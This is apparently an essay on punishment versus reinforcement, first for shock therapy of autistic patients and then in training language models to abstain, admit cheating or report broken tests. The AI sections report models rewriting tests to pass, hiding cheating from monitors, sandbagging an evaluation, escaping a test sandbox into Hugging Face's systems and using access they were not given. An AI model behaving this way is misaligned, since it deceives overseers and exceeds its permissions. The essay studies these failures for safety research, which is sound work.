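In 2022, a task force of the Association for Behavior Analysis International, the field's main professional body, reported on the use of shock. The task force reviewed the published research and visited the Judge Rotenberg Educational Center in Canton, Massachusetts, the only American institution that still uses shock. It concluded that therapists should use shock only under highly restrictive conditions, but that the evidence "does not support a wholesale ban of the procedure."

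The association's Executive Council could not agree on a single statement, so it offered members two. Position A opposed shock except in extreme circumstances. The members chose Position B, which opposed it under any condition.

*Contingent Electric Skin Shock*, a 2023 dissent by Nathan Blenkush and two colleagues, all from the center, accepts most of the report but argues that Position B doesn't follow from it. That is logically correct, because a report that finds the evidence insufficient for a total ban can't be the reason for one. But the members didn't have to base their vote on evidence alone. Someone who thinks it is wrong to hurt patients deliberately could accept the whole report and still vote for B. Blenkush and colleagues treat that as ideology interfering with science, though the right to effective treatment asserted by Van Houten and colleagues is also a moral claim that no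 experiment established.

Their main example is a woman they call Ms. A. Over decades of treatment, staff recorded 123,784 destructive behaviors, 5,354 violent restraints and 343 staff injuries. They tried 20 drugs and 329 variations of behavioral treatment without success. In 2019 they began to use shock, and her problem behavior stopped immediately. After so many failures, the change is unlikely to be a coincidence. But the people reporting her case work for the center that shocked her, and one success can't show how often shock fails or what it does to people over many years.

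Blenkush and colleagues also criticize a standard textbook for claiming that therapists can treat even life-threatening behavior without painful punishers. They point out that none of the studies the textbook cites compared the alternatives with shock or involved behavior as severe as their patients'. This complaint is reasonable, but the missing comparison is just as much of a problem for their own claim that some people have no effective alternative. They add that the center has often succeeded without shock or psychiatric drugs when well-regarded clinics had failed. If so, failed treatment elsewhere is not good evidence that a patient needs shock.

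According to the dissent, before anyone at the center receives shocks, a Massachusetts judge considers the person's preferences, the likely side effects and the outlook with and without treatment, and an independent lawyer represents the person. The task force had written that clients don't give assent, which Blenkush and colleagues call inaccurate because the judge hears what each client wants. However, the judge can still overrule a client's objection, so hearing it is different from letting the client refuse.

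Before delivering a shock, staff also check that the behavior occurred. The check prevents mistakes, but it delays the shock, which makes it a weaker punisher. The delay can last up to two minutes under the center's policy, though Blenkush and colleagues say it is usually much shorter. When shock is new to a client, staff use a faster procedure, and they switch to the slower one after the behavior has become rare.

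### The devices in court and in Congress

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, first proposed banning the devices in 2016. JD Supra reported at the time that the agency knew of only one facility using them, on an estimated 45 to 50 people, and that most practitioners had already moved to positive methods. The ban was therefore aimed at that facility and could do little to change ordinary practice.

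| Date | Decision | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | The FDA bans the devices for self-injury and aggression | Whether they carry an unreasonable and substantial risk |
| July 2021 | A federal appeals court overturns the ban | Whether the FDA may ban a device for some uses and allow others |
| December 2022 | Congress changes the law so that the FDA may do this | The same question about the FDA's powers |
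| September 2023 | Massachusetts' highest court lets the center continue | Whether the state could end a 1987 settlement with the center |
| March 2024 | The FDA proposes the ban again | Risk, as in 2020 |

According to the FDA's *Medical Device Bans*, the agency can ban a device that presents an unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury that new labeling can't correct. It doesn't need proof that the device has injured anyone. The risks it lists for shock devices are depression, anxiety, symptoms of post-traumatic stress, worse self-injury, pain, burns, tissue damage and shocks from malfunctions. It also notes that some people who wear the devices have trouble communicating pain or giving consent. Before 2020, the FDA had banned only two other kinds of device, artificial hair fibers and powdered medical gloves.

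Both evidence and political pressure influenced the 2020 ban. MedTech Dive reported that it came almost six years after the FDA had convened an advisory committee on the subject, and that lawmakers had been pressing the agency to end a practice they called barbaric. The ban had little time to affect anyone before August 2020, when the FDA suspended it for people who were already using the devices and had, or would need, a doctor's plan for coming off them.

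The appeals court then overturned the ban without deciding that the shocks were safe. The FDA had left similar devices legal for other purposes, such as quitting smoking, and the court held that the law didn't allow the agency to ban a device for only one use. The House passed a bill in 2022 to outlaw the shocks, but according to Mother Jones' *FDA may finally make it illegal to shock autistic kids as punishment* (2026), the Senate never passed it. Congress instead gave the FDA the power to ban specific uses that December, as part of a larger law, the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act.

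In the separate Massachusetts case, state officials wanted to end the 1987 settlement, which limited their power over the center, but the court left it in force. The center's founder, Matthew Israel, had already resigned in 2011 after being accused of interfering with an investigation.

When the FDA tried again to ban shock devices in 2024, one of its officials estimated that about 50 people had treatment plans that included or allowed shock, according to RAPS's *FDA tries again to ban electroshock devices*. The number was about the same in 2016. Nearly 800 people and groups commented, and most supported the ban. In a joint letter in November 2024, ASAN's *FDA proposed rule banning electrical stimulation devices* (2024), advocacy groups asked the government to issue the ban as soon as possible.

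The government still hadn't done so two years later. A federal agenda set May 2026 as the date for a final rule, and Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported that month that a decision could be imminent, but the month ended without a final rule. According to Filter's *White House Releases Long-Overdue Federal Rulemaking Agenda*, the next agenda moved the date to November, and the FDA would ban the devices only if it again found the risk unreasonable.

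In late October 2026, the ban was still only a proposal, and the center could legally go on using shock. *Executive Order Review Search Results*, the official list of rules awaiting White House review, had 173 entries, including FDA rules on infant formula and sunlamps but none on shock devices. Agencies usually have to send important rules for this review before issuing them, so a ban in November looked unlikely, though still possible.

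### What autistic critics object to

Zoe Gross of the Autistic Self Advocacy Network calls the shocks torture. River Bradley, an autistic person who commented on the FDA's proposal, wrote that people at the center "are getting punished for things like not taking off their coat" and for screaming when shocked. Defenders of shock usually justify it by pointing to people like Ms. A. That justification would not cover shocking someone for keeping a coat on. A public comment isn't enough to establish how often this happens, but the center could show it by publishing a count of the behaviors that lead to shocks.

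Many autistic critics also object to treatment without painful punishment. One complaint is that extinction can cause trauma. Leaf and colleagues report that some activists regard all applied behavior analysis as abuse.

Critics of reinforcement object mainly to what therapists use it for. Amy Sequenzia, an autistic writer, criticizes behavior analysts for treating non-autistic behavior as the ideal. Suppose a therapist gives a boy sweets for keeping his hands still, and he stops flapping them. Nobody has hurt him, but if flapping was how he calmed himself, he has lost something useful only to look less autistic. Some critics add that children in such programs learn to mask, or hide, their autism.

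Leaf and colleagues, who include autistic people and parents as well as behavior analysts, reply that masking is implausible because researchers used standardized, objective measures, such as IQ scores, placement in ordinary classrooms and diagnostic criteria. This doesn't answer the criticism, because masking means behaving in ways that other people take for non-autistic, and a child who masks well might also do well on a measure of how autistic he appears. To find out how masking harms him, somebody would have to ask him, perhaps years later.

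Critics also say that 40 hours of treatment a week is too much for a small child. Leaf and colleagues answer that 40 was an average in Lovaas's program, that children already spend 30 to 35 hours a week in school, and that those who receive more hours of treatment tend to do better. They also say that no data link any number of hours to harm. The lack of such data is reassuring only if researchers looked hard for harm, and Leaf and colleagues don't show that they did. More hours could also be linked to more progress partly because families stop or cut back when a child is miserable.

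The field has conceded some points to its critics. Leaf and colleagues recommend setting therapy hours for each child and checking regularly whether the child seems happy. They also report that some practitioners have stopped trying to reduce repetitive movements or increase eye contact, apparently in response to the criticism. Critics persuaded some therapists that these goals weren't worth pursuing, and new findings about which treatments work had little to do with the change.

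Some critics also object to positive behavior support. The National Autistic Society, a British charity, contrasts it favorably with applied behavior analysis, but these critics see it as a way to bring the same methods into schools under a more acceptable name. They are right that a kinder method can still serve a bad goal. Parents, therapists and most critics agree that a child who gouges his eyes needs help to stop, though they may disagree about how. If a child flaps his hands, the therapist first needs a reason to change the behavior at all, and an experiment showing that sweets work better than scolding doesn't provide one.

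## Rewarding language models for abstaining

Developers who train language models also have to choose between penalizing an unwanted behavior and reinforcing an alternative. The unwanted behavior is hallucination, or producing plausible but false statements, and the alternative is abstention, such as answering "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

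Kalai and colleagues partly blame scoring for language models guessing when they are unsure. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and none for an error or an abstention, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Training with right-or-wrong rewards has the same flaw, because it reinforces lucky guesses but never abstention.

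### When abstaining pays

Let C, A and W be the rewards for a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, and let p be the model's chance of being right. Answering earns pC + (1 − p)W on average, so abstaining pays better when

A > pC + (1 − p)W

Solving for p gives the threshold below which a model should abstain:

p < (A − W) / (C − W)

| Correct | Abstain | Wrong | Abstain if the chance of being right is below |
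|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% (never) |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 75% |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.3 | −1 | 65% |

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold t and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, the formula then gives a threshold of exactly t. A threshold of 75% needs a penalty of 3. (They print 2, which would set it at 67%.)

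They also want each test's instructions to include its threshold, because without it a model with 60% confidence cannot determine whether it should answer. They want this scoring in the best-known tests because developers can ignore a separate test for hallucination.

The threshold describes which choice scores best. Whether training produces a model that makes that choice is a separate matter.

### Three scores instead of two

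Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, compared two rewards. One gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained two models, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a set of factual questions called CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents to consult. These are the results for the Llama model on CRAG with documents:

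| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Two-level reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Three-level reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The three-level reward halved the wrong answers but reduced correct ones by 3.7 percentage points. On questions that almost no method got right, the model with the three-level reward abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model with the two-level reward was wrong nearly every time.

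The drop in correct answers was larger on other question sets. Across all four sets, the same model averaged 44.4% correct when trained with the three-level reward and 52.2% with the two-level one. Wei and colleagues mainly judge models by the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. This score equals the average three-level reward, so it naturally favors the model trained on that reward. The choice between the two models depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

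They also tried rewards of −0.5 and +0.5 for abstaining, which put the threshold at 25% and 75%. The model abstained on 15.4% of questions with the lower reward and 33.7% with the higher one, so abstention rose with the threshold, as predicted.

### Why reward and penalty are interchangeable here

Wei and colleagues trained their models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares each answer with a group of answers to the same question:

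advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes an answer more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. Suppose a group contains one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers.

| Scores for correct, abstain, wrong | Group average | Advantage of the correct answer | Advantage of the abstention | Advantage of each wrong answer |
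|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, −1 | −0.25 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |
| +2, +1, 0 | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.30 | −0.90 |

Adding 1 to every score raises the average by 1 but doesn't change the differences between scores or the standard deviation. The two sets of scores therefore produce identical updates in any group, even though one seems to punish wrong answers and the other seems only to reward better ones. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the updates either.

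A slap is very different from a missed sweet for a child, but in this kind of training, a penalty and a missing reward differ only in their size relative to the other scores. It is therefore more useful to ask whether the honest option scores higher than the bad one. With right-or-wrong scoring it doesn't, because abstaining gets the same score as a wrong answer.

The algorithm can also erase the differences in size that the developer set between rewards and penalties. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that this happens when a model rarely answers. If a group contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. A lone correct answer among seven abstentions gets +2.65. The training then works as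 if the penalty were 1, which moves the confidence threshold for answering to 50%. A developer who chose a penalty of 9 could end up with a model that answers when it is only 60% likely to be right.

### Abstaining on everything

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that the rewards +1, 0 and −1 can make a model abstain far too much. When they trained models on factual questions, abstentions rose quickly while correct answers declined, and the models often ended up abstaining on every question.

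Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions. The abstentions in these groups always score above average, so they become more likely. Once a group contains only abstentions, every score is the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing more from that question.

The reward for abstaining makes a large difference. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on multiple-choice medical questions, giving +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

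| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Before training, the Granite model got 46.8% of the questions right and the Qwen model 67.5%. Granite's abstentions jumped when the threshold rose above its overall accuracy. Qwen, whose accuracy was higher than every threshold in the table, never stopped answering. Both results fit the best strategy for a model that can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which is to answer everything when its accuracy is above the threshold and nothing when it is below. But Jha and colleagues tested the models on only about 100 questions, so the close fit may be partly luck.

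*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) tested a similar prediction in seven settings. Each setting offered a model a guaranteed reward for an answer nobody checked and a larger reward for an attempt that passed a check. In one, the unchecked answer was "I don't know" and the attempt was a solution to a grade-school math problem. In all seven settings, no model stopped attempting when attempts earned more reward on average at the start.

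Che and colleagues also treat low accuracy as a condition for collapse, meaning that answering every question must score worse than abstaining on every question. The model's decisions about whether to answer must also be similar across questions, so that training on hard questions makes it abstain on easy ones too. Within ten training updates, models in their experiments stopped answering questions they could still solve.

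Developers usually add a term to the training objective that pulls a model back toward its original behavior. In the simplified models that Che and colleagues analyzed, this pull and the push from the reward are both multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the probability of answering. The product is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the pull weakens as the model stops answering, which is when the pull is needed. Over the same period, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero, which looks like progress on a graph.

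A model can also fail to start abstaining. On open-ended math problems, the Granite model said "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before training, although its instructions invited it to. Training can't reinforce a response that never occurs, and after training with rewards alone the model still never abstained. Therapists deal with this problem by prompting a child's first requests. Jha and colleagues similarly first trained the model on examples with a random 30% of the correct answers replaced by "I don't know". It then abstained on 39% of the problems, but the extra step removed far more correct answers than wrong ones. The model got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with 66% right and 34% wrong for the model that never abstained.

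### Proposed repairs

Gao and colleagues score an abstention based on the other answers in its group. It gets −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any of them is correct, and +1 if none is. They first train the model on part of the data with ordinary right-or-wrong scoring, so that it improves at answering before it learns to abstain more.

With this method, the Llama model got 42.7% of the questions right and 16.7% wrong, compared with 34.9% and 11.5% under the fixed three-level reward. The method discourages abstaining even when only one answer in the group is correct, so it suits a developer who can tolerate a fair number of errors.

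*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes another method, UCPO, which uses only groups that contain both a correct and a wrong answer. This excludes the groups that Gao and colleagues blame for the collapse. However, questions that the model always gets wrong then can't directly train it to abstain.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, vary the reward for abstaining with the question's difficulty. They start from a reward of 1 − 2p, where p is the share of attempted answers in the group that are correct. This reward is +1 when every attempt fails, 0 when half succeed and −1 when all do. Using it directly raised the group's average reward on hard questions, which weakened the advantage of the rare correct answers. They therefore calculate advantages from the usual rewards of +1, 0 and −1, then add 1 − 2p to the advantage of each abstention.

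Pan and colleagues argue that a fixed reward for abstaining treats all questions as equally difficult. But a fixed reward of 0 already favors abstaining when p is below 0.5. Their reward, 1 − 2p, has the same threshold, because it exceeds the average reward for answering, 2p − 1, only when p is below 0.5. It strengthens the preference on each side of that threshold. It also rewards abstaining more than the fixed reward does in groups with no correct answer, which could make collapse more likely. On a benchmark built to test abstention, TIAR did better than the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 sets of questions, and Pan and colleagues trained each model only once.

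Che and colleagues take abstention out of training altogether. The model has to answer every question and state its confidence c, a number from 0 to 1. It earns a reward for being correct, plus a score of

1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The average score is highest when c equals the model's true chance of being right, so both overconfidence and underconfidence cost points. After training, a developer can withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below a chosen threshold, and can change the threshold without retraining the model. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) uses the same kind of score and reports that it improved both accuracy and the match between stated confidence and actual success.

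Too much abstention makes a model less useful even when it doesn't stop answering completely. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a test that gives models retrieved documents, reports that fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain raised its correct abstentions from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model then attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

Grading mistakes can make this worse. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that if a grader wrongly rejects correct answers to one kind of question, the model may stop answering those questions, sometimes after only twelve rejections. The model could still give the answers when the experimenters prevented it from refusing. The overall abstention rate wouldn't show this problem, so developers need to count refusals for each kind of question.

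### Whether abstention lasts

Suppose a model has learned to abstain, and its developers then train it to solve math problems with rewards only for correct answers. If a group of sampled responses contains a correct answer, any abstention in the group scores below average and becomes less likely. If no response is correct, all the scores are equal and the model doesn't change. This training can therefore directly reduce abstention but not increase it.

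This goes further than the usual test for resurgence because the training also resumes reinforcing guessing. It is as if the boy's teacher stopped honoring his break card and went back to giving him breaks for hitting himself.

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models on about 40,000 competition math problems, rewarding only correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct said "I don't know" to 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Gao and colleagues saw the same model go from abstaining on 32.5% of factual questions to none. Its share of correct answers rose from 23% to 37%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 44.5% to 63%.

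Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) built *AbstentionBench*, the benchmark that Pan and colleagues used. They tested versions of a model called Tülu 3 that its developers had saved after each stage of training. The last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify, made the model worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) also traced poor abstention to reasoning training by comparing models with and without it.

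None of these experiments began by deliberately rewarding abstention, so they show only the loss of whatever abstention ordinary training had produced. A direct test would reward a model for abstaining until it did so reliably, then reward only correct answers and keep measuring how often it abstained.

Bottman and Oblomkov come closest to this, though they rewarded an honest response other than abstaining. Their model had to say whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts. When it didn't follow, the model could bluff that it did for a guaranteed reward, or try for a larger reward by showing that it didn't. When honest attempts earned only 92% as much reward as bluffing from the start of training, the model was at most 47% honest after 160 steps. When it first trained with generous rewards for honesty and then switched to the lower ones, it stayed at least 67% honest in three runs.

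But the generous phase had raised the model's success rate from 66% to 77%, so honest attempts still earned about 7% more reward than bluffing after the cut. In another case, a model stayed 83% honest even though honest attempts earned 7% less reward than bluffing at the time of the cut. These results suggest that a behavior can survive a modest cut in reward, especially if the model has become better at it, but they don't show what happens when the reward disappears.

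A safer approach is to keep rewarding abstention during later training. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the math problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded only "I don't know" on those. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then abstained on 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on grade-school math was 85%, compared with 90% without the replacements. It also abstained on 99% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 9%, although this training used only math problems. A smaller model hardly changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also trained a small model partly on unanswerable questions, and reports that the model refused answerable questions only slightly more often.

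Even with unanswerable problems included, Shi and colleagues' reward encourages guessing on answerable problems that the model can't solve. On those problems, "I don't know" and a wrong answer both get zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

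## Rewarding language models for admitting and reporting

A language model that can't solve a coding task may rewrite the tests so that they pass, which is a form of reward hacking. Developers can penalize this when they detect it. They can also reward the model for admitting afterwards that it cheated, or for reporting that a task is broken instead of cheating on it.

Reporting competes with cheating, but admitting doesn't, because a model admits to cheating only after it has cheated. Suppose the boy hits himself, gets his break, and then truthfully tells his teacher what he did. If she thanks him, he may become more truthful about hitting himself, but hitting still gets him the break. Using his break card competes with hitting because it gets him the same break. A report that the tests are broken works like the card, since the model makes it instead of cheating.

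### Penalties for detected cheating

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described penalizing a model when its written reasoning showed that it planned to cheat. The model learned to hide such reasoning and went on cheating. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) cites this result as a reason for caution about penalties. Later work suggests that penalizing a model's outputs can have a similar effect.

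Penalizing cheating can teach a model to hide it, because the penalty applies only to cheating that a monitor detects. Suppose a training algorithm compares four answers to a problem the model can't solve. Two are honest failures that score 0, one is a detected cheat that scores −1, and one is an undetected cheat that scores 1. The average is 0 and only the undetected cheat scores above it, so training makes that answer more likely, along with whatever kept the monitor from noticing the cheating.

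Wong and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems that it could pass by redefining the function that ran the tests. They penalized answers flagged by either of two monitors: a larger language model that judged the answers, and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They repeated each kind of training ten times, and with both monitors most runs still ended in cheating.

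The cheats also came with more reassuring text when the language model was judging them. An explanation followed the code in 29% of cheats, compared with 5% without a monitor. The share with labeled printouts of test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features made the judge slightly more likely to miss the cheat.

To test whether the monitors were just too inaccurate, Wong and colleagues simulated some that made mistakes at random. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as realistic ones that had been equally or more accurate before training. A model can learn to exploit a judge's tendency to accept code that comes with a friendly explanation, but it can't exploit random mistakes this way.

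The reward available for honest work also affected how much the model cheated. With the 90% accurate simulated monitor, Wong and colleagues estimated an average reward of about 0.8 for cheating and 1.25 for an honest attempt, since the model could solve roughly 35% of the problems. Adding easier problems to training reduced cheating both with and without a monitor. This resembles the finding that mild punishers work better on people who can get reinforcement in another way.

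Penalties sometimes work well. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), penalties for detected cheating kept the cheating rate below 20% in a model that had already learned to cheat, and the model continued to improve at the real task. The experimenters also tried inoculation prompting, in which they told the model to exploit the loophole during training and then removed that instruction. This also reduced cheating but badly damaged the model's legitimate performance.

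Penalizing a model without rewarding anything can make it stop trying. *RLVP* (2026) describes a theorem-proving model that lost points for errors and could not gain any. In all three runs, the model learned to avoid errors by not attempting proofs. Adding some positive credit fixed this in only one run in three. The penalized errors were ordinary mistakes, though, so the result is only weak evidence about cheating.

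### Admissions that earn nothing

Models that cheat usually don't explain what they did. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks that they couldn't complete honestly. The models clearly explained the problem to the user in only 72 of the 264 cases where they cheated (27%). A message that "all tests pass" can be literally true after a model has edited the tests, so a user could easily miss the cheating. Asking models in advance whether they would cheat is not a good substitute for honest reports, since GPT-5.6 never endorsed a shortcut when asked about hypothetical dilemmas but cheated on 86% of the impossible tasks.

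Whether a model admits failure after ordinary training depends largely on chance. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, used a puzzle in which a model must combine four numbers to reach a target. They first taught the model to say when it had failed, then trained it 20 separate times with rewards only for correct solutions.

The 20 resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average share admitted was 63%, compared with 68% before this training. The share rose in ten models and fell in the other ten, so a developer who trained only one could have concluded either that the training made admission more common or that it made it less common.

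Random sampling alone was enough to cause such differences. Feng and colleagues restored one model to its exact state halfway through training and continued from there ten times, changing only the random sampling of its answers. The final rates of admission ranged from 11% to 88%. The use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question," drifted in the same way, ranging from 0% to 90% when nothing determined when the model should use it. When a marker in the prompt determined this, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training.

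Admissions are also at a disadvantage when the algorithm gives one score to a whole answer. The model admits failure only in answers that have failed, so the admission gets the same low score. This is like a teacher scolding the boy for hitting himself just as he is telling her about it. In a small pilot, Feng and colleagues protected the admission from the answer's score, and admissions rose by 19 percentage points on average. Larger follow-ups didn't show that this made results reliably more consistent across training runs.

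### Confessions

OpenAI has tried giving admissions their own reward. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a second output, called a confession, after its answer. In the confession, the model lists what the answer was supposed to do, says whether the answer did each thing, and mentions any uncertainties or conflicts. Another language model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty.

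The answer keeps its reward even if the model confesses to cheating. If confessing took that reward away, the model would have an incentive to deny cheating. An honest report that the answer followed all its instructions also earns the confession reward, so the model can earn it without misbehaving.

A model that can fool the judge of its answers might also be able to fool the judge of its confessions, but Barak and colleagues argue that confessing honestly could still earn it more reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of passing the tests by cheating, so cheating has the higher expected reward. If it then denied cheating, it might also have a 50% chance of being believed. Confessing would still have a higher expected reward than lying if the judge accepted honest confessions more than 50% of the time.

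They expect it usually would. A model that cheated on purpose can show exactly how it did so, which is easier than solving the original problem. The judge of that confession has to check only one claim, whereas a judge of the answer has to look for every possible error. But the argument fails if training makes false denials more convincing than honest confessions, so it needs a test with a judge that models can fool.

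In that test, Barak and colleagues used the same weak judge for answers and confessions. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, such as 12 words and then 18, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences whether or not the number was right. During training, the judge became worse at detecting broken instructions in the answers, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

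This is good evidence that a judge too weak to grade an answer can still reward honesty about it. The case is a favorable one, though, because a judge can check the length of a particular sentence once the confession identifies it. A false denial about something that leaves no trace would be harder to catch.

In other tests, models had often said they weren't sure whether their bad behavior had broken an instruction, and training made them more likely to say that it had. Training worked less well in two situations, one of which was confusion. A model that misunderstood an instruction was less likely to confess honestly than one that broke it on purpose, since it may not have known it had anything to confess.

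The other was sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Scoring above 50% would prevent the model's deployment. After confession training, its confessions were worse in this evaluation. Barak and colleagues found that most of the cases were borderline. The model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it did so to stay below the limit. That omission seems serious, because without the motive, a developer might think the model didn't know the answers.

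Confessions can also miss problems that their fixed questions don't cover. And as Barak and colleagues acknowledge, confessions report bad behavior instead of preventing it. Cheating still earns its full reward, so the confession reward gives the model no reason to cheat less. The model can cheat, confess and collect both rewards, whereas the 11 hospital patients whose problem behavior was still as effective as their requests had to choose between the two.

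Developers can still use confessions to find tests that need fixing. But if they penalized the answers that models confessed to, models would again have an incentive to lie.

### Tasks without a safe exit

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of their restricted environment during a cybersecurity test and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of the main causes. The models rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible, and some tried increasingly risky methods.

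The test had 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission. The test's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, though a task that no model has solved isn't necessarily one of them. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part in the message board.

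Earlier training had sometimes rewarded the same kind of persistence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that was supposed to give a social media post a particular time, although the interface had no way to set one. The agent found access that it wasn't meant to have, used it to change the time, and earned a reward. Reporting that the interface couldn't set the time would have been more useful to a developer, but the grader checked only whether the time had changed.

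OpenAI was investigating its own models, and it improved its monitoring after learning what to look for. The investigation can show that the agents' risky behavior was concentrated on unsolved tasks, but not how they would have behaved if they could have earned reward by stopping.

### A tool for reporting broken tests

In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) gave models an alternative to reward hacking on tasks with known defects. She used nine programming problems whose tests rejected some correct solutions or contained wrong data. Eight recent models from five families attempted each problem five times per condition, for 360 runs in each. A run counted as reward hacking if the model edited the test files or submitted a memorized or copied answer instead of computing one.

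In one condition, the model had a tool for reporting a defect to an independent authority. In another, it had a written policy prohibiting reward hacking. A third condition provided both, and a fourth provided neither.

| Condition | All eight models | The two Gemini models | The other six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% | 40% | 18% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 33% | 9% |
| Written prohibition | 9.7% | 31% | 3% |
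| Both | 5.3% | 21% | 0% |

The tool and the prohibition both helped, and the combination helped most. If each had the same proportional effect with or without the other, the combined rate would be about 6.2%. The actual rate was 5.3%, a difference of only three fewer runs, so there is little sign that either made the other more effective.

All the remaining reward hacking came from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash cheated more often with only the tool or only the prohibition than with neither. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) similarly found that Gemini 3 Flash attempted to cheat on 30% of cybersecurity tasks without a warning, 70% with a standard warning and none with a severe one. GPT-5.4 cheated less with each stronger warning. An instruction that works on one model may therefore not work on another.

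Reporting defects didn't lead the models to solve fewer problems. They solved 50.6% with neither addition and 52.5% with both, according to separate checks that didn't rely on the broken tests. Of the 154 reports, 153 identified the real defect, and only two came from runs in which the model also cheated.

That near-total separation fits the idea that reporting replaces cheating, but many of the reports probably came from runs in which the model would have been honest anyway. With the tool alone, models made 59 reports, but only 31 fewer runs had reward hacking. When Gomez added the tool to the prohibition, models made 95 reports, and 16 fewer runs had reward hacking.

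Even without the tool, the models could have used their answers to report a defect. Across all conditions, including one with a single sentence of warning, they expressed concern about the tests in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44% of runs, but told the user about it in the submitted answer in only 12%. Therapists face a similar problem when a child knows how to make a request but doesn't make it until someone prompts him.

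Gomez told the models in the tool's instructions that reporting "is always preferable to gaming the tests", so the effect of having the tool can't be separated from the effect of being told to use it. She also selected models that had cheated on at least 8% of runs in an initial screening. The study used only nine problems, on which the initial rate of reward hacking ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%, so the results may not apply to other kinds of task.

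Gomez didn't train the models. They received no reward for reporting and, because the prohibition was an instruction, no penalty for violating it. The experiment shows that an available alternative can reduce cheating, but it doesn't compare reinforcement with punishment.

### Paying for reports

After the July incident, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that reward a model during training for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification, or stopping safely when it needs to. It did not report any results.

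As of December 2026, no known experiment had directly compared penalizing cheating with rewarding an honest alternative. *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026) compared training models to report their misbehavior with training them to refuse or ignore harmful instructions, but neither approach used a penalty.

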